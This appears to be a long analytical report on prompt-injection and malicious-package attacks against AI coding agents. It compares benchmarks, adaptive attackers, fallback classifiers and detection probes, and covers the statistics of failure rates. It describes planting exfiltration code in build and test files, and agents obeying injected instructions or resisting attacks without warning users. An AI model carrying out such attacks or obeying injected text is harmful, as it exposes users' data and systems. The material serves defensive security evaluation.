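The exact rates also call for some caution. In another test on the same ten projects, again with instructions in the README, compliance was 8% or lower in five of six conditions. That is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 25.7%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The study also used only one model in one harness. Its method of distinguishing reading the instructions from obeying them is more useful to other researchers than its exact percentages.

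### Malicious code in build files

To test the code route, Zhu and colleagues took 20 popular open-source projects, including the Python library Requests and the JavaScript library axios, and added code that would send a system file to a test server. For the installation task, they put the code in the file that builds or configures the project: setup.py in Python, package.json in JavaScript, a Makefile or its equivalent in C, and build.gradle in Java. Half of the attacks had the harmful code in the target file, and the rest had it in a separate script that the target file started.

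When the user asked Codex to install and run a project, the attack succeeded in 24.9% of about 480 runs. Codex warned the user about the malicious code in 34.9% of runs. In 50% of runs, it finished the installation without leaking the file.

Reading the file has a different effect here than in the experiment by Day and colleagues, where text could do no harm until the model saw it. Malicious code can run unread, so opening the file gives the model a chance to notice it first. The percentages that Zhu and colleagues give for their 162 installation runs without extra configuration make it possible to work out the counts:

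| Build file | Runs | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opened it | 140 | 37 (26%) | 50 (36%) |
| Agent did not open it | 22 | 11 (50%) | 0 |

Only 22 runs fall in the second row, and the researchers did not randomly assign agents to read or skip the file, so the difference could have other causes. Still, it fits the obvious explanation that an agent can't object to code it hasn't seen. Opening a build file exposes the model to any malicious text in it, but may also protect the user from malicious code. The experiment included no persuasive text, so it can't show which effect is stronger when a file contains both malicious code and such text.

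Zhao and colleagues compared text and code using the same agent, OpenClaw, and the same models. They ran the agent on a virtual machine with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts that they controlled. One group of tests used a Python package that looked like a development tool and ran malicious code when imported. The malicious code was in the package's ordinary modules, not in its setup.py or pyproject.toml, so these tests did not cover poisoned build files.

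All four package attacks succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and two of the four succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers ran each case once and caution that four cases are too few to estimate a rate. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 was far more resistant to text attacks than to the package attacks, which didn't need to persuade the model of anything. Only one of 150 attacks in emails, local documents and online tutorials succeeded against it.

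In the same study, strangers' instructions in group chats succeeded in all 15 cases against all five models. OpenClaw's harness gave messages from other group members the same role label as messages from the agent's owner, so the models received the strangers' words as user instructions. Hierarchy training would not prevent this failure, because the strangers' messages would still rank as high as the owner's.

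Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for incoming text and a set of rules that checked each tool call before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex, these defenses stopped every attack in the benchmark from achieving its goal. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, the rules sent 8 of 899 tool calls to a person for review and blocked one. But the researchers wrote some of the rules for the kinds of attack in their benchmark, and they say the result does not guarantee safety in general.

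### How the user's request changes the risk

Most experiments keep the user's request fixed and vary the attack. Zhu and colleagues instead kept the attacker's goal fixed and varied the task, the wording of the request and the agent's standing instructions. Changing the task made the largest difference.

| User's request | Location of malicious code | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user | Task finished and attack failed |
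|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% | 34.9% |
| Install and run the project | Build file | 24.9% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% | 44.7% |

Attacks succeeded about five times as often when the user asked the agent to run tests as when the user asked it to fix a bug. (The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 4.5, but its own percentages work out to 5.3.) Both tasks used the same kind of file, so the comparison is fair. Much of the gap may arise because running the tests executes the file containing the malicious code, whereas an agent can often fix a bug without running that file.

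The comparison between running tests and installing is less clear, because the researchers changed the file along with the request. They argue that agents audit build files but treat test files as infrastructure to run. In axios, for example, the agent noticed a suspicious installation hook in package.json and warned the user. When asked to run the tests in the same project, it read the poisoned test file and ran it without comment. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers would need to give agents both requests with the malicious code in the same place to separate the effect of the request from that of the file.

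Building a package from a PKGBUILD can run the software's own tests, so a defender should treat test files as code that may run during installation, even if nobody mentioned them.

The wording of the request had a smaller effect. The researchers collected prompts that people had posted on social media, grouped them by style and rewrote each task in three of those styles. The attack success rate ranged from 20.5% for very short, indirect requests to 26.5% for vague requests full of typos, compared with 25.8% for the plain version. After adjusting for the task and standing instructions, only the short style showed a statistically significant difference from the plain one.

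The paper gives two conflicting reasons for this: that short requests lead the agent to explore more thoroughly and find the malicious file, and that they lead it to do less. The second explanation fits the data better, which makes short requests a weak defense if the work still has to be done. Agents given short requests opened the malicious file about as often as the others, but they finished fewer tasks (54.7% against 62.3%). In one matched pair of runs, the agent with the short request made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the malicious test.

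Liu and colleagues found that changing the request had little effect on how often attacks succeeded. They tried five versions, including an entirely different task, and 15 to 19 of 20 attacks succeeded with each. With only 20 attacks per version, they could have missed a moderate difference. The type of file probably matters too, because an agent looks for its instruction files whatever the task, while code in a test file does nothing until something runs it.

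Telling the agent to be careful helped less against malicious code than it did against malicious text in the experiments by Day and colleagues. When Zhu and colleagues added security rules to a set of ordinary standing instructions, the share of runs with a warning rose from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack success rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, which could be due to chance. Some warnings came only after the malicious code had run. A warning protects the user only if the harness waits for an answer before executing anything else.

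### Who notices an attack

Human readers did no better at spotting malicious text in READMEs. Kao and colleagues gave 15 people with technical backgrounds three READMEs each and asked them to mark sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal. Just over half of the 45 reviews contained no comment on the malicious text, and another 40% criticised only grammar or phrasing. In the few remaining reviews, the reader vaguely sensed that something was inappropriate but did not identify the instruction.

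The researchers avoided mentioning security because they wanted to know what people notice in everyday reading. The result is a good reason not to rely on a casual glance at a README, but it doesn't measure what a person would catch when checking a file for malicious instructions, as ArchWiki recommends AUR users do with build files.

Kao and colleagues also tried 12 scanners from a security toolkit and six language models as detectors. Neither group found the attacks reliably without also flagging too many harmless files. The scanner result is narrower than the number of scanners suggests, because only one of the 12 looks specifically for prompt injection. Others check for things like toxic language, mentions of competitors or excessive length, and another blocks executable code, which would make it useless for installation guides. The language models were a more relevant test.

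An agent can resist a malicious instruction without telling the user about it. CodeIPI, a benchmark in Inspect Evals, therefore scores resistance and detection separately. It gives agents a bug to fix in a project that may contain malicious text, with 35 tasks that include an attack and 10 that don't. Resistance is the share of attacks that the agent did not carry out, detection is the share of attacks that it explicitly pointed out, and completion is the share of all tasks in which it fixed the bug. The results for April 2026 follow.

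| Model | Resistance | Completion | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.6% | 100% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 73.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.1% | 91.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.7% | 44.4% | 0% |

The 2.9% is a single case. In every other case where a model resisted, it ignored the malicious text without telling the user. The user would get a fixed bug but no warning that the project was dangerous, and might then follow the same README by hand or run a less resistant agent on the project. None of the models refused any of the ten clean tasks, so they did not have to stay silent about malicious text to avoid false alarms on those tasks.

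Task completion should be measured alongside attack resistance, because an agent that gives up early or can't work out how to run a command may look secure for the wrong reason. GPT-4o mini resisted as many attacks as GPT-4o but fixed fewer than half of the bugs. In a more extreme example from Zhu and colleagues, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of their lowest attack success rates, at 6.6%, but the same table records no completed tasks in 610 runs. Either the agent failed its tasks or the scoring was faulty, and in both cases the low rate is poor evidence of security.

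CodeIPI's scores are approximate. Each attack counts for nearly three percentage points, and the agents had a standing instruction that warned them about injections. Inspect Evals also corrected the scoring program five days after publishing these results, because it had not checked tool results for leaked secrets. The agents may therefore be somewhat less resistant than the table indicates.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

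These figures can't be combined into a typical success rate for attacks through project files because the experiments measure different events. OpenDevin's blocked attempt to send a private file would count as a failed attack under the main measure used by Kao and colleagues. CodeIPI also blocks the network, but it counts an attack as successful if the planted secret appears in the agent's output. In the experiment by Day and colleagues, the agent only had to run a harmless script, and a model that did so might have refused to delete files or upload a password.

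The mix of attacks in a test can change the attack success rate as much as the model does. Zhao and colleagues report an overall rate of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, or 18 successes in 169 cases. Fifteen of those successes came from the group chats with the wrong role label. Without those chats, the rate would be 1.9%, which is the more relevant figure for an agent that installs packages and never joins a group chat.

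The experiments also differ in the permissions they give agents. Liu et al. and Zhu et al. let agents run every command without approval. Their results are relevant to people who work that way, but are probably too pessimistic for a product that asks for approval first or has a classifier review commands. A maximum, such as the 85% for READMEs, is also not directly comparable to an average over many tasks.

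Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable because they hold most of these things fixed. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in two harnesses on the same tasks, and attacks succeeded in 22.6% of runs in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode. With GPT-5.5 in Codex, the rate was almost the same, at 23.0%. However, OpenCode finished fewer of its tasks, so it may have avoided some attacks by doing less.

For coding agents that install packages, the largest gap in this evidence is how they respond to malicious text in build files. None of the six experiments used a PKGBUILD. Zhu and colleagues used real build files but planted only code. CodeIPI has five tasks with malicious text in pyproject.toml, a Python build file, or in other configuration files, and the four models with published breakdowns each failed at most one of them. Five tasks are too few to establish whether build files are safer or more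 dangerous than READMEs. The wording of the malicious text was also fixed, and Liu and colleagues had already seen the same 20 attacks go from 0 successes to 19 after they were reworded.

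## Tests with attackers that adapt to the model

A test with fixed wording may measure the choice of words as much as the model's resistance, as the reworded attacks of Liu and colleagues showed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers a fixed set of attacks and attackers that trained on the test scenarios. A single attack from the fixed set succeeded against Fable 5.1 about 0.1% of the time. In coding tests, the stronger of two trained attackers succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts. All of those successes were against an older model, which answered in Fable 5.1's place after a safety classifier passed it the request.

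Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model did as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported progress for Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic announced an upgrade to Fable in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.1 is therefore one version old, but its results show in detail how much a score depends on the attacker and the safeguards.

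### Why a fixed set of attacks can flatter a model

A static benchmark is a set of attacks written before the test begins. It takes few resources to run and gives every model the same test. But a model can score well on it without being hard to attack. Its developer may have trained it on similar attacks, or the attacks' writers may have designed them for a different model. Also, nobody revises an attack when it fails.

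Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *The attacker moves second* that tests using only old attacks overstate how well a defence works, because attackers can study the defence once it is released. They designed new attacks for 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. Most of these defences had kept attack success rates near zero in their original tests, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

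Suppose a model resists 99 of 100 styles of injected text and always falls for the remaining one. A fixed test set that omits that style gives an attack success rate of 0%, and a set that draws equally on all the styles gives 1%. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually find the style that works and use only that one, so the rate approaches 100%.

Some attackers only revise an attack after it fails, while others also train beforehand on the same tasks or on similar models. The test is easier for a model that has trained against the same attacker, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had with GPT-Red. Even so, TechRepublic reported that indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

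### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan, the security company that tested GPT-6 Astra, holds public competitions in which people write prompt injections and try them on leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* Most of these researchers work for Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and the rest work for the British and American government institutes that test AI models.

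Gray Swan built a benchmark from the attacks that competitors submitted. The version in Anthropic's card has 37 scenarios covering coding, the use of other tools, and computer use through a graphical interface. A successful attack does harm that is hard to undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files, compromising a system or sending money. After removing duplicates, Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. The benchmark is static, but it is harder than most because people had already refined these attacks against real models.

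The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1 did worst in computer use, where the attack success rate was 4.1% for 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in other tool use. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% over all scenarios for 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Two days later, OpenAI published a rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which would put it just ahead of Gemini, but the order is uncertain because OpenAI's figure comes from a slightly different set of Gray Swan attacks.

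Comparisons between different companies' models are less reliable than comparisons between Claude models because the safeguards differed. Gray Swan tested Claude with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers, but without the company's defences against prompt injection. It tested the other models through their public services, and Anthropic does not know whether those include additional safeguards. The classifiers and any additional safeguards could make a model look more resistant than it is by itself.

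An attack tailored to one model in a competition tends to work better on that model than on others, so Anthropic now leaves out any model that was a target. Dropping those older models let it include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. No model in the comparison now faces attacks designed specifically for it, which makes the comparison fairer but also means the benchmark probably underestimates what an attacker could do after studying one of these models.

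Fable 5.1's attack success rates are also based on only five successes in 7,124 runs. That is enough to establish that these attacks rarely work on it, but not to measure small differences between kinds of task.

### Attackers that train on the test scenarios

For coding, Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on the same scenarios against the latest models without further training. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario, or 8,000 in all. Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

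The September card has results for two versions of Shade. Gray Swan trained the newer, stronger one for longer and on more varied attacks. The results in the table were measured without prompt injection probes, which are detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. "Thinking" is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

| Model | Thinking | Older attacker: attempts | Older attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
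|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | On | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | On | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | On | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 3.61% | 29 of 40 | 84.94% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.15% | 4 of 40 | 40.30% | 40 of 40 |

The models and scenarios were the same in both tests, so the increase in successful attacks is due to the attacker. Opus 5 resisted 97% of Shade's attempts in the older test, but only 9% in the test with the stronger version.

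The ranking of the models also changed. Opus 5 did much better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much worse against the stronger one. Thinking had no consistent effect. Against the stronger attacker, it halved the attacker's success rate for Sonnet 5 but slightly raised it for Opus 5. A developer could easily choose a different model or setting depending on which test they saw.

Sonnet 5 was the most robust model in both tests, although it belongs to a cheaper tier than Opus and Fable. Its robustness is partly explained by the older test, where it answered every request itself while the others passed many of theirs to an older model.

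Fable 5.1 was safer in coding than in computer use on the Gray Swan benchmark, but the order was reversed under Shade. In Anthropic's Shade tests on 14 computer-use scenarios, only 2 of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded against the model. For Fable 5.1, the static benchmark's low coding figure was more misleading than its computer-use figure.

Anthropic ran Shade only on its own models, and Gray Swan had trained Shade against earlier Anthropic models, so these results don't show that Claude is easier to attack than competing models. A competing model with no published result of this kind might do better or worse.

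### Requests that went to the fallback model

Fable 5.1 runs behind classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology. When the cybersecurity classifier is triggered, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, to keep the strongest model away from people who want to misuse it. But a prompt injection designed to steal passwords can look like a hacking request, so the classifier may also send attacks on innocent users to Opus 4.8.

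In the coding tests, Opus 4.8 often answered requests sent to Fable 5.1. With the older attacker, it answered 95% of those that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the cases Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was against it. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests and followed no injected instructions. These figures imply that the stronger attacker succeeded on nearly nine in ten of the requests Opus 4.8 answered.

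Fable 5.1 answered only the 2,826 requests that the classifier did not flag as hacking, and the attacks in those requests may have been weaker. The zero is good evidence about requests of that type, but it is little evidence about the requests that never reached Fable 5.1, so it does not show that the model is immune to the stronger attacker.

The results for Opus 5 suggest that this kind of selection matters. With the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests to Opus 5. If it had failed on 9.77% of them, as it did when standing in for Fable 5.1, these failures alone would have given Opus 5 a failure rate of 5.6%. The actual rate was 2.68% with thinking and 3.61% without, so Opus 4.8 failed less often on the requests it received from Opus 5, presumably because they were a different mix.

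In other tests in Anthropic's card, some attacks on Fable 5.1 itself succeeded. On the Gray Swan benchmark, four of the five successful attacks were on Fable 5.1 and one was on the fallback model. Anthropic also tested browser agents with attacks first developed against Claude Opus 4.7. Without additional safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, 8 of them with no fallback involved. Opus 4.8 answered in 11% of the attempts but accounted for 20 of the successes.

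Opus 4.8 may really be much easier to attack. In a separate audit, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 behaved slightly worse with its fallback models than without them, because the fallbacks answered some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused. That audit measured misaligned behaviour in general, so it is only indirect evidence. The attacker's training could also explain part of the difference. If the earlier models that Shade trained against included Opus 4.8 or a close relative, its attacks would suit Opus 4.8 better than they suit Fable 5.1.

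Running the attacker against Fable 5.1 with the classifier turned off should help separate these explanations. Outside testers can't do this because Anthropic now requires them to leave its blocking classifiers on as a security measure.

The fallback model also provides a direct comparison of static and adaptive testing. On the static Gray Swan benchmark, where most fallbacks happened in coding scenarios, Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.1 in 1,653 runs and failed once. Against the stronger Shade, which is adaptive, it failed nearly nine times in ten, also as the fallback. The scenarios were different, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

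Someone who chooses Fable 5.1 for its resistance to prompt injection may get an answer from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, just when a file contains something suspicious. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### What probes add

Prompt injection probes reduced the attack success rate in nearly every coding test, but by very different amounts. The table gives the results for models with thinking on. "Reduction" compares the share of successful attempts with and without probes.

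| Model | Older attacker, with probes | Reduction | Stronger attacker, with probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.05% (18 of 40 scenarios) | 78% | 12.80% (36 of 40) | 77% |
| Fable 5 | 2.42% (20 of 40) | 75% | 34.09% (39 of 40) | 61% |
| Opus 5 | 0.39% (11 of 40) | 85% | 18.21% (40 of 40) | 80% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.09% (5 of 40) | 70% | 15.76% (35 of 40) | 19% |

With probes, Fable 5.1 has the lowest attack success rate against the stronger attacker, ahead of Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 gained little because the probes stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that would have worked on it. With thinking off, they stopped even fewer, and its rate fell only from 40.30% to 37.51%. The attacks that can fool Sonnet 5 may be the hardest for probes to detect. If so, a defender can't use the results for one model to estimate how much probes will help another.

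Probes had far less effect on the number of scenarios in which the stronger attacker succeeded at least once, which fell from 38 to 36 for Fable 5.1 and stayed at 40 for Opus 5. Probes make a user much safer against a single attempt, but an attacker who can make 200 attempts still nearly always succeeds.

These gains may also be larger than they would be against an attacker who knows about the probes. Anthropic says Shade was trained against earlier Claude models but does not mention probes in that training. If Shade was not trained to evade detection, the argument from Nasr and colleagues applies to the probes as much as to the model.

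The same caution applies to the card's best result, from the browser test. With auto mode on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and one succeeded against Fable 5. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that reviews the agent's actions. But the attacks came from earlier work against Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to auto mode. The coding results cover only the probes, and adding the action classifier could lower the 12.80% further.

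### How the published coding figures rose

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, even after 200 attempts and without additional safeguards. The model was more vulnerable when it used a computer through a graphical interface, where a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

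The coding figures have risen since then.

| Published in 2026 | Model tested | Successful attempts in coding |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | 0% |
| June | Opus 4.8 | 2.09% |
| June | Fable 5 | 0.41% |
| September, older attacker | Fable 5 | 9.70% |
| September, older attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% |
| September, stronger attacker | Fable 5 | 86.87% |
| September, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% |

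The June figures are from the Fable 5 system card, as reported by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is hard to interpret because the model changed and the attacker may have changed too.

Fable 5 is more informative because it appears three times. Its rate rose from 0.41% in June to 9.70% in September, even with what Anthropic calls the older attacker. One reason is that the September tests were the first to include fallbacks, and Opus 4.8 gave 99% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5. The September figure therefore reflects Opus 4.8 almost entirely.

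But this can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.8 had a rate of only 2.09% in June, so switching to it should have raised Fable 5's rate to only about 2%. Something else must have changed between June and September, perhaps the attacker's training, the scenarios or the safeguards. The further rise from 9.70% to 86.87% is easier to explain because Gray Swan replaced the attacker and kept the scenarios.

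Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic corrected the error in September, but comparisons between results with and without thinking in its earlier cards for these models are unreliable.

The 0% result in February probably reflects an attacker that was too weak to find the model's weaknesses. The table is not evidence that Claude became easier to attack during 2026. On the Gray Swan benchmark, where every model faced the same attacks, Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 and Opus 5.

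### Whether the stronger attacker is realistic

Anthropic says the stronger attacker represents a "highly permissive threat model" rather than the threats it expects in practice. Shade trains on the same scenarios used in the test and then gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic still considers the test useful and will use it as its main coding benchmark.

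The objection about training on the test scenarios is valid, because Shade was trained on the same 40 tasks used in the test. Its success rate would probably be lower on a task it had never seen, but these results don't show how much lower. A test on new scenarios would measure the difference, but Anthropic reports none for its coding tests.

The other two objections are weaker for malicious packages. Anyone can use commercial coding agents, and a request to install a popular package is easy to predict, so an outside attacker knows more about the target than they would about a company's private system. They also don't need to attack the same person repeatedly, because everyone who asks an agent to install the package gives the attack another chance. Anthropic makes a similar point about email, where one message sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises those inboxes.

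An attacker who publishes a package risks discovery, since anyone can inspect it and a single report may be enough to have it removed. But agents may not report it. In the CodeIPI results, models that resisted an attack almost never told the user about it.

The realistic success rate for a package attack probably lies between the benchmark's 0.3% and the stronger attacker's 56.87%. That range is too wide to be much help to someone deciding whether to let an agent install software. It is also unclear how closely the 40 scenarios resemble installing software, because Anthropic describes them only as coding environments and doesn't say how many involve a build file.

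## What a small failure rate means over many runs

People run coding agents many thousands of times, so even a small failure rate can add up to a large risk. The standard formula for calculating that total assumes that every run is equally risky, but a few situations carry most of the risk of prompt injection. An average rate therefore overstates the danger in most situations and understates it in those few.

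### The basic formula

Suppose each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells you nothing about the others. One run goes well with probability 1 − p, and n runs all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of them fails is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, this comes to 10% for 10 runs, 63% for 100 runs and more than 99.99% for 1,000 runs.

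Anthropic's results can be used to check the formula because they include both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded (the scenario-level rate). In September's coding tests with the older attacker, 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would be expected to break 99.6% of scenarios, or practically all 40, but the attacker broke 27. The table adds three results, one of them from Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5. All four results are for models with thinking on and without prompt injection probes.

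| Test | Successful attempts | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios the formula predicts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding, September | 2.68% | 200 | 39.8 of 40 | 27 |
| Sonnet 5, coding, September | 0.30% | 200 | 18.1 of 40 | 7 |
| Fable 5.1, browser, September | 2.64% | 10 | 25.8 of 110 | 10 |
| Opus 5, computer use, July | 0.54% | 200 | 9.3 of 14 | 1 |

The last row is the most extreme. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, an average of 0.54%, but all of them were in one of the 14 scenarios. The attack success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, 14 times the average, and it was zero in the other 13.

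The fallback model can't be the only reason for this pattern, because Sonnet 5 answered all its own requests and its failures were just as concentrated.

### The corrected formula

The correction is to give each scenario its own failure probability, pᵢ, apply the basic formula to each one, and then average the results over all m scenarios:

(1/m) × the sum, over all scenarios, of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

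Averaging failure rates across scenarios before calculating the effect of repeated attempts can greatly overstate how many scenarios an attacker will break. If 40 scenarios each have a failure rate of 2.5%, 200 attempts on each will break about 99.4% of them. If one scenario always fails and the other 39 never do, the average rate is the same, but even 200,000 attempts on each will break only that one. Calculating the effect of repeated attempts for each scenario first, then averaging, can never give a higher figure, because further successes against a broken scenario don't break any others.

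*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents, uses the same order of steps for a related measure, the probability that k trials of a task all succeed. For each task, it calculates the share of possible groups of k trials with no failures, then averages over tasks. If an agent passes nine of ten trials, only half of the possible groups of five have no failures.

Uneven risk also explains why success rates level off as attackers make more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time, and an attacker with ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, fairly close to the 38% that the basic formula predicts. For 100 attempts the formula predicts 99%, but the actual figure was 63%. By then the attacker had broken most of the vulnerable scenarios, and the remaining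 ones were harder. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported a rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts in computer use, where the formula predicts almost exactly 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern in Anthropic's July card, with a rate of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for 15, where the formula predicts 38%.

Using the corrected formula for a different number of attempts requires the failure rate of each scenario, but Anthropic's cards give only totals. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends that benchmarks report the variance and worst-case performance over repeated runs as well as the mean. For prompt injection, a list of rates by scenario would be more useful than a more precise average.

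### What zero failures can establish

A test with no failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below some limit, which depends on the number of runs. At 95% confidence, the limit is the failure rate p at which the probability of seeing no failures in n runs, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals 5%. For large n this limit is close to 3/n, so statisticians call this the rule of three.

Fable 5.1 followed no injected instructions in the 2,826 requests it answered itself under the stronger attacker. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.11%. For the 369 requests it answered under the older attacker, the limit is 0.8%. Ten clean runs, the number that Bagmar and Saraf used for each pairing of agent and scenario, leave room for a failure rate of up to 26%. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small n, so this figure comes from the full equation.)

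These limits hold only if the runs are independent and come from the situation of interest, and the 2,826 requests meet neither condition. They came from at most 40 scenarios, and many runs of one scenario are little evidence about another. Counting scenarios instead of requests, zero failures in 40 is consistent with as many as 7% of similar coding situations being vulnerable. The sample also includes only requests that the safety classifier let through to Fable 5.1. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likewise argues that attack success rates in general mean little if the test prompts do not represent the cases the rate is supposed to cover.

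In 33 of the 40 coding scenarios, Sonnet 5 resisted all 200 attempts. By the same rule, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5% in any one of those scenarios, which is five times the model's average over all 40.

Finding no successful attacks in a test is stronger evidence when something other than the model's behaviour guarantees that result. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a defence that blocks harmful actions whatever the model decides. No attack achieved its goal, even though the models complied with injected instructions at a rate of 0.317. The test used only 30 malicious cases per model, so from the count alone the true success rate could be almost 10%. The evidence for the defence is mainly its design, and the test checks that the design works.

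### One attacker, one user and one package

"Many runs" can mean an attacker trying repeatedly, a user running an agent every day, or many agents reading the same package. Each case needs a different calculation.

An attacker who tries repeatedly can learn from failures, so the attempts aren't independent. In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate. For some models the count rose faster after several thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found a working strategy and reused it. Of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% succeeded, and these broke 13 of 37 scenarios. Participants chose which scenarios to attack, so some of the other 24 may have remained unbroken because few people tried them.

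An attack success rate applies only to runs in which the agent encounters an attack. Most files in everyday use are harmless, so applying the rate to every run greatly overstates the user's risk. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent does 5,000 tasks a year, one task in 1,000 involves a malicious file, and the agent fails on 1% of those. The user can expect five encounters a year and has about a 5% chance of at least one compromise, whereas applying the 1% rate to all 5,000 tasks would make a compromise look certain.

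A year without trouble is weak evidence that the agent resists attacks well. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of attacks on web agents, treats a low attack success rate as evidence of robustness only if the agents were usually exposed to the attack. If an agent never encountered the attack and gave no security warning, the study labels the run inconclusive.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 agents read the same poisoned build file and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it. The expected number of compromises is 10,000 × 0.1%, or ten. If the risks are equal and independent, the actual number will usually be between 4 and 17, and the chance of no compromises is less than one in 10,000. The attacker doesn't need any particular agent to fail, so the attack can be worthwhile even at a failure rate that a single user would find reassuring.

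### Why failures come together

Those 10,000 agents are unlikely to fail independently, because many of them would use the same model to read the same file. If the injected text works on one agent, it will probably work on others.

Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of attacks that had succeeded in the competition, using the same models. At least half of the reruns on the Claude and GPT models succeeded. If success depended only on luck, spread evenly over all attempts, reruns on the three Claude models would have succeeded about as often as the original attempts, 0.5% to 1.3% of the time. So most attacks on these models fail, but one that has worked once is likely to work again. The models date from 2025, and most ran with thinking turned off, but the gap between the two success rates would have to shrink a great deal for failures on newer models to be independent.

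Correlation changes how likely each number of compromises is, even though the expected number stays the same. The table uses the same illustrative average of 0.1% and the same 10,000 readings, but varies how the risk is distributed over malicious packages.

| How the 0.1% average arises | Chance that the package compromises anyone | Compromises if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading of every package has a 0.1% risk | Nearly 100% | About 10 |
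| One package in 100 fools 10% of its readers | 1% | About 1,000 |
| One package in 1,000 fools all its readers | 0.1% | 10,000 |

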